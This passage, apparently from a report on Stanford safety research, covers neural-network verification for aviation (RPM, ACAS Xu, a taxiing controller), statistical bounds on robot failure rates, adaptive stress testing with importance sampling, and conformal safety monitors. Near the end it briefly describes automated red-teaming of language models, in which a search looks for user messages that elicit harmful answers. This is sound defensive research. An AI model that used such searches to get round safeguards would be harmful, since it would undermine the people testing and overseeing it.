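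Vincent and Schwager also tested the ACAS Xu rule about an intruder approaching from straight ahead on four of the networks. They compared RPM with Reluplex, Marabou and the fastest existing exact method for reachable sets, which uses a structure called a face lattice and works through the network layer by layer. The times are in seconds on a single processor core.

| Network | Result | RPM | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
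|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁,₇ | Unsafe | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| N₁,₈ | Unsafe | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 | 1.49 |
| N₃,₈ | Safe | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 | 40.13 |
| N₅,₆ | Safe | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 | 54.07 |

RPM is so fast on the unsafe networks because it can stop at the first polyhedron that contains a violation. On the safe networks, it had to cover the whole region and took about twice as long as the face-lattice method. Katz and colleagues had found no violation in 42 of the 45 networks, so the two unsafe ones are presumably among the three they left out. The benchmark is small, with only four networks and one rule, but RPM's advantage on unsafe networks follows from the algorithm's design and should carry over to other cases where violations are easy to reach.

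The 2022 paper extends RPM's guarantees from a fixed number of steps to all time. In its largest example, a neural network steers an aeroplane taxiing at 5 m/s towards the runway's centreline, using images from a camera on the wing. Vincent and Schwager combined the controller, a learned model of the camera images and a learned model of the aeroplane's motion into a single ReLU network. Its only inputs are the distance from the centreline, up to 5 metres, and the heading error, up to 15 degrees, both in either direction.

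RPM took 44 hours to divide this space into 93,298 polyhedra. The authors found two stable points at which the modelled aeroplane can settle. Around each one, they computed a region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the aeroplane is certain to converge to that point. An ideal controller would presumably have one stable point, on the centreline, so finding two may indicate a flaw in the controller or in one of the learned models.

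### NASA's aviation projects

The taxiing example fits a larger NASA project, "Safe Aviation Autonomy with Learning-enabled Components in the Loop", which ran from September 2020 to August 2024. NASA funded it through the University Leadership Initiative (ULI), which supports aviation research by university teams. NASA's *ULI Round 3 Awards* lists Marco Pavone as principal investigator and Kochenderfer and Schwager among ten co-investigators from universities, industry and a government-funded laboratory. It was not a Center project, although all three Stanford investigators have roles at the Center.

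The website for *Safe Aviation Autonomy*, a NASA University Leadership Initiative project, describes a future in which autonomous air taxis make millions of flights a day. The team set out to verify neural networks for perception and planning, and to build monitors that detect when a learned component is uncertain and hand control to trusted software. It also aimed to extend safety assurances from single aircraft to whole fleets. Both RPM papers acknowledge a University Leadership Initiative grant. NASA's award list doesn't include grant numbers, but the grant very likely belonged to this project, given Schwager's role and the dates. The Reluplex paper is older and credits Intel.

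In August 2026, NASA announced another Stanford project, "Safety Across Lifecycle of Learning-Enabled Avionics Systems: Safety Data Flywheel". Somil Bansal, also an affiliate of the Center, leads the four-year project. Neither this announcement nor the longer one on NASA's main site names anyone else on the team, so it isn't clear whether Schwager is involved. The project aims to develop avionics whose safety is continually reinforced during operation, which goes beyond a single proof before the first flight.

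### Larger networks

Exact methods scale poorly. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. RPM's running time depends on the number of polyhedra, which is very roughly Nⁿ for a network with N units and n inputs. By this estimate, a network with 300 units has about 90,000 polyhedra with two inputs and 2.4 trillion with five. The ACAS Xu runs were probably feasible only because the rule restricts the inputs to a small region. Users can't reliably predict the number of polyhedra without counting them, so they can't tell in advance how long a run will take.

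One response is to compute bounds on the output instead of its exact range. For x between 0 and 2 in the earlier example, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2 and ReLU(x − 1) between 0 and 1. Subtracting these ranges gives an output between −1 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1, so these bounds are enough to prove that the output never reaches 3, but they can't rule out 1.5. Such methods handle larger networks but produce false alarms, which tighter bounds can reduce.

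Another response is to keep safety-critical networks small, as the ACAS Xu developers did to save memory. This is reasonable for a controller with five inputs but less so for a camera system, and it doesn't make exact analysis feasible for the language models that now take up much of the Center's programme. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a verification framework for convolutional networks, the usual type for images. When describing Reluplex, it still cites the ACAS Xu networks, first tested nine years earlier, as the sign that the technique could work on real systems.

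### Specifying what the camera should see

Even a fast verifier needs a rule to check. The ACAS Xu rules were comparatively easy to write because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. The researchers still had trouble with one rule, which required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers decided this behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory.

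Nobody can write a comparable rule for "sees the runway correctly" in terms of pixels. The taxiing study instead specifies how the whole machine must behave, as Seshia and colleagues proposed. The aeroplane must converge to a stable point, whatever the camera network computes along the way. The proof then needs a model of the camera's view, and Vincent and Schwager used a network based on images from a flight simulator. This network produces only one image for each position and heading, so the proof doesn't cover changes in the runway's appearance caused by rain, shadows or fresh tyre marks.

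This is a practical problem for certification because, according to the avionics company Collins Aerospace, civil aviation rules assume that developers completely specify and verify a component's correct behaviour before it operates. Collins worked with Stanford and two other organisations on a DARPA project that added monitors to check learned components during operation. In a demonstration on Boeing's system for autonomous taxiing, the team simulated a defect in a learned component, and the monitor intervened and kept the system safe. With a monitor, developers don't need to specify every correct image, but somebody still has to decide what should trigger the monitor and show that the backup is safe.

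Developers are already building machine learning into safety-critical systems, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has proposed objectives for certifying AI, but *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports criticism that developers can verify some of these objectives only empirically and others not at all.

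## Validation: estimating how often a robot fails

Exact proofs aren't possible for a robot arm that pours ice under the control of a large neural network that uses camera images. The network is too big, and nobody has a complete model of how ice cubes slide out of a cup. But engineers can run the arm many times, count the failures, and use statistics to estimate the failure rate without knowing how the network works.

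The simplest case is a test without any failures. Suppose a drone completes 100 independent flights and never crashes. If its true crash rate were q, the chance of this clean record would be (1 − q)¹⁰⁰. That is about 37% for a crash rate of 1%, 5% for a rate of 3%, and almost zero for 10%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a 10% crash rate but hardly any against 1%. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for q gives a bound for n flights:

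q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 100 flights without a crash, we can say with 95% confidence that the crash rate is at most about 3%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 crash-free flights, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. At ten minutes each, three million flights would take 57 years. The 95% confidence means that if many teams tested drones this way, at most about 5% of them would get a bound below their drone's true crash rate.

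### Guarantees from Schwager's lab

In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023), Vincent, Feldman and Schwager apply this reasoning to any robot that engineers can simulate. The Center lists such guarantees as Feldman's topic. When some runs fail, the bound is the highest failure rate that would produce so few failures at least 5% of the time. One crash in 100 flights raises the bound from 3% to 4.7%.

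The paper also bounds three measures of cost, where the cost of a run could be its landing error or energy use. The first is the average cost. The second, value-at-risk, is the level that the cost stays within on a chosen share of runs, such as 90%. The third, conditional value-at-risk, is the average cost over the worst runs, here the worst 10%. The bound on value-at-risk is one of the observed costs. With 29 runs, the highest cost can serve as this bound, because the chance that all 29 fall below the true 90% level is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. The bounds on the two averages also require a known maximum cost, since a very rare disaster can raise an average without appearing in the sample.

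These bounds don't depend on how complicated the robot is, but they assume that the simulator exactly represents the real robot and its uncertainties, and that the runs are independent and identically distributed. Vincent and his co-authors acknowledge that neither assumption will ever hold exactly.

They checked the bounds on simple running, walking and swimming robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For each measure, they estimated the true value from 10,000 runs and then calculated the bound 1,000 times, each time from 100 new runs. All four bounds held at least as often as the stated confidence level, which was only 80%. The bounds on failure rate and value-at-risk were quite tight, while those on the averages were looser.

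When several controllers are compared, the one that performs best may just have had lucky runs. In the paper's example, a simulated robot hand has 20 candidate plans for turning an egg of uncertain weight and friction. If each plan's bound holds with 80% confidence, the confidence in the lowest bound could be as low as 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. To bring it back to 80%, each bound has to hold with 98.9% confidence. In 500 repetitions, the corrected bounds met the target and the uncorrected ones did not.

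The next paper, *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration with the Toyota Research Institute, needs no simulator. It studies robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations, which researchers commonly test fewer than 50 times. The paper gives a lower bound on the success rate or, if each run gets a score, a bound on the whole distribution of scores. The method still requires independent runs under unchanging conditions. Testing until enough runs succeed, or letting the light change at sunset, violates this requirement, so the paper recommends fixing the test plan in advance.

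The main hardware test used an arm trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. With another red object added, the arm succeeded in 4 of 50 runs. In a second setting with no other red objects, it succeeded in 38 of 50. With 95% confidence, its success rate is at least 3.5% in the first setting and 64.1% in the second. A user who needs a 60% success rate could therefore deploy the arm only in the second setting.

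The researchers also changed the colours in five simulated tasks. This badly hurt performance in two tasks but had little effect in the other three, for no obvious reason. For each task, they calculated 100 bounds on the success rate, each from 40 runs, and compared them with the success rate over 1,000 runs. The bounds held in 90% to 97% of cases, close to the intended 95%.

Later work has reduced the number of trials needed to compare robots. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute and Princeton University, presents a method that lets testers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without invalidating the statistics. The method needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier ones. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend this to measures more detailed than success or failure. Two of Schwager's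 2024 co-authors, Masha Itkina and Haruki Nishimura, worked on the 2026 paper, but Schwager did not.

### Searching for failures

In a 2025 interview with Stanford HAI, Kochenderfer said that the AI community concentrates on building systems and has given relatively little attention to evaluating them rigorously before deployment. Developers often run huge numbers of simulations before they find one failure, and they need many failures to identify the causes and estimate a rate. Slides by Mansur Arief, then at Stanford, for *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025) suggest that demonstrating airliner-level safety this way could take five years with 16 simulations running in parallel.

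*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing is mainly for the first two, and importance sampling is for the third.

Suppose a drone takes two seconds to fly through a doorway and crashes only if a strong gust hits it in both seconds. Each second has an independent 1% chance of a strong gust, so one flight in 10,000 ends in a crash. A hundred random flights would probably all succeed.

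In adaptive stress testing, a second program controls the wind in the simulator and searches for gusts that make the drone crash. It earns a reward for a crash and a smaller one for a near miss, with a penalty for wind that rarely occurs. At first it chooses gusts mostly at random. After each flight, a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the choices that earned more reward. A single gust in the doorway pushes the drone towards the frame, so the program learns to repeat that gust, and later flights test a second one after it. The penalty for rare wind steers the search towards two ordinary strong gusts instead of a hurricane.

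The search works without access to the system's internals. In an aircraft collision avoidance application described by the Stanford AI Lab, researchers couldn't read the simulator's state and controlled events only through the seed of its random-number generator. A company could allow outside testing this way without revealing its design. Koren's (2021) thesis, *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, supervised by Kochenderfer, added an open-source toolbox for applying the method to other systems.

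The search is designed to produce crashes more often than they really occur, so the share of flights that crash does not measure the real crash rate. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws each disturbance x from a proposal distribution q(x), which makes failures common, and gives each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the real probability of x. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of runs.

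Suppose the proposal for the drone raises the chance of a strong gust from 1% to 50% in each second. About 250 of 1,000 simulated flights then crash. Each crash has a weight of (0.01/0.5)², or 0.0004, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0004/1,000, or one in 10,000, which is the correct rate. The typical error is about 5% of that rate. Ordinary random simulation would need about 3.3 million flights to be as precise.

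A good proposal is much harder to find when nobody knows in advance what causes the crashes. Corso and colleagues note that an algorithm must find many failures before it can learn a good proposal. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), from Kochenderfer's group, uses a fast statistical stand-in for the system to decide which cases to simulate next. The group applied it to a neural network that detects runways, and the method was being used to supplement certification work for the US Federal Aviation Administration. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) instead adapts the disturbances to the situation at each moment. Its experiments used 50,000 runs per estimate and checked the results against 10 million ordinary runs.

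*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers these methods. MIT Press scheduled it for November 2026. The related Stanford course, *Validation of Safety Critical Systems*, covers failure search and probability estimation, then formal methods such as reachability analysis.

Kochenderfer's students have also applied stress testing to language models. Houjun Liu presented a poster on ASTRA-RL, a reinforcement learning version, at the 2025 annual meeting of the Stanford Center for AI Safety. His talk on the October 2026 programme was "Adaptive stress testing for safer, more secure, and less deceptive language models". The idea carries over fairly naturally, with a user's messages in place of the gusts and a harmful answer in place of the crash. But it is harder to decide what counts as a failure and to estimate how likely a given message is.

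### A bound or an estimate

The Stanford AI Lab article ends with the open question of how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when a search finds no failure. The zero-failure bound quantifies this for random trials, but an unsuccessful search gives no comparable number because the algorithm may have searched in the wrong places.

Importance sampling can also miss failures that occur only in conditions its proposal leaves out. Suppose low sun also causes a crash on one flight in 1,000 by blinding the drone's camera, but the proposal never includes low sun. The estimate stays at one in 10,000, while the true rate is about 11 times higher, and nothing in the results reveals the error. With 3,000 random flights, there would be about a 96% chance of seeing at least one crash.

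The search is still more useful for a developer who wants to improve the drone, because a recorded crash in a doorway shows what to repair, unlike a bound of 3%. The repaired drone is a different system, so the count of random trials has to start again. It therefore makes sense to search first, fix the failures found, and run the random trials on the final version.

The two approaches are also beginning to merge. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives an importance-sampling estimate a guarantee that holds for a finite number of runs. This would give a failure search some of the rigour of the bounds from Schwager's lab.

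### Simulators and changed conditions

Neither approach provides much information about conditions that the tests left out. The ice-pouring arm's 64.1% bound, for example, doesn't apply once a second red object appears. Vincent and colleagues reply in the 2024 paper that engineers should test directly in the new setting, because people are bad at predicting which changes will matter. The advice is sound, but it only covers changes that somebody has anticipated.

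To account for errors in the simulator, the 2023 paper gives a more cautious bound by adding an allowance for how far the real failure rate could exceed the simulated one. The user sets this allowance. Five percentage points, for example, would raise the 3% bound to 8%. In tests on a simulated walking robot, the bound held at the stated confidence level whenever the actual difference in failure rates was within the allowance. The authors acknowledge that choosing the allowance may be difficult. The bound also cannot fall below the allowance, so with an allowance of just 0.1 points, even three million simulated runs without a failure cannot bring it below one in 1,000.

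Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, object that the guarantee is valid only if the assumed gap is correct, and that cautious guesses about the gap make the result less informative. Their alternative counts only real trials as evidence. Before each trial, a program uses the predictions of many simulators to bet against every possible value of the robot's true average performance. It rules a value out once the bets against it have multiplied their starting money by 20, which corresponds to 95% confidence. Poor simulators lead to poor bets, which leave a wider range of possible values but don't make the guarantee false. In their experiments, the ranges were about 52% narrower than those from existing methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer. This method answers the objection about simulators well, but the real trials must still resemble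 the conditions of use.

A failure search depends on the simulator too, and importance sampling also needs the right probabilities. If strong gusts occur 2% of the time instead of 1%, the drone's crash rate is four in 10,000. The tester can correct the estimate by reweighting the old runs instead of simulating new ones, but reweighting cannot add a crash that the simulator cannot produce.

Kochenderfer accepts that simulation offers no hard guarantee. He told Stanford HAI that developers "can only help build a safety case", and that a coarse model may greatly overestimate or underestimate safety. He recommends following realistic simulation with a limited deployment. He cites the robotaxi company Waymo, which began in a few places, used what it learned there to improve its simulations, and then expanded. Two of his textbook co-authors, Sydney Katz and Robert Moss, have founded Valgo, which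 builds risk models for insuring autonomous machines. Their talk on the Stanford Center for AI Safety's October 2026 programme was about monitoring safety performance continuously.

Schwager's lab has also moved towards monitoring. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) have a person watch a robot and stop it whenever it becomes unsafe. The system records the state at each stop and later raises an alarm when the robot comes close to one of those states. It sets the alarm distance using the fact that a new failure is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the old ones. With 19 recorded failures, a new one has an 18-in-20 chance of being among the 18 closest to the others, so a cutoff set at that rank misses at most 10% of failures on average. The team used the method to make a drone controller more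 cautious and tested it in 30 flights.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated flights to learn when a test pilot should abandon a manoeuvre. The guaranteed miss rate in the drone work depends on future failures resembling the recorded ones, and Feldman and his co-authors advise collecting data under the conditions expected in use. A new kind of failure could still occur far from every recorded state without setting off an alarm.
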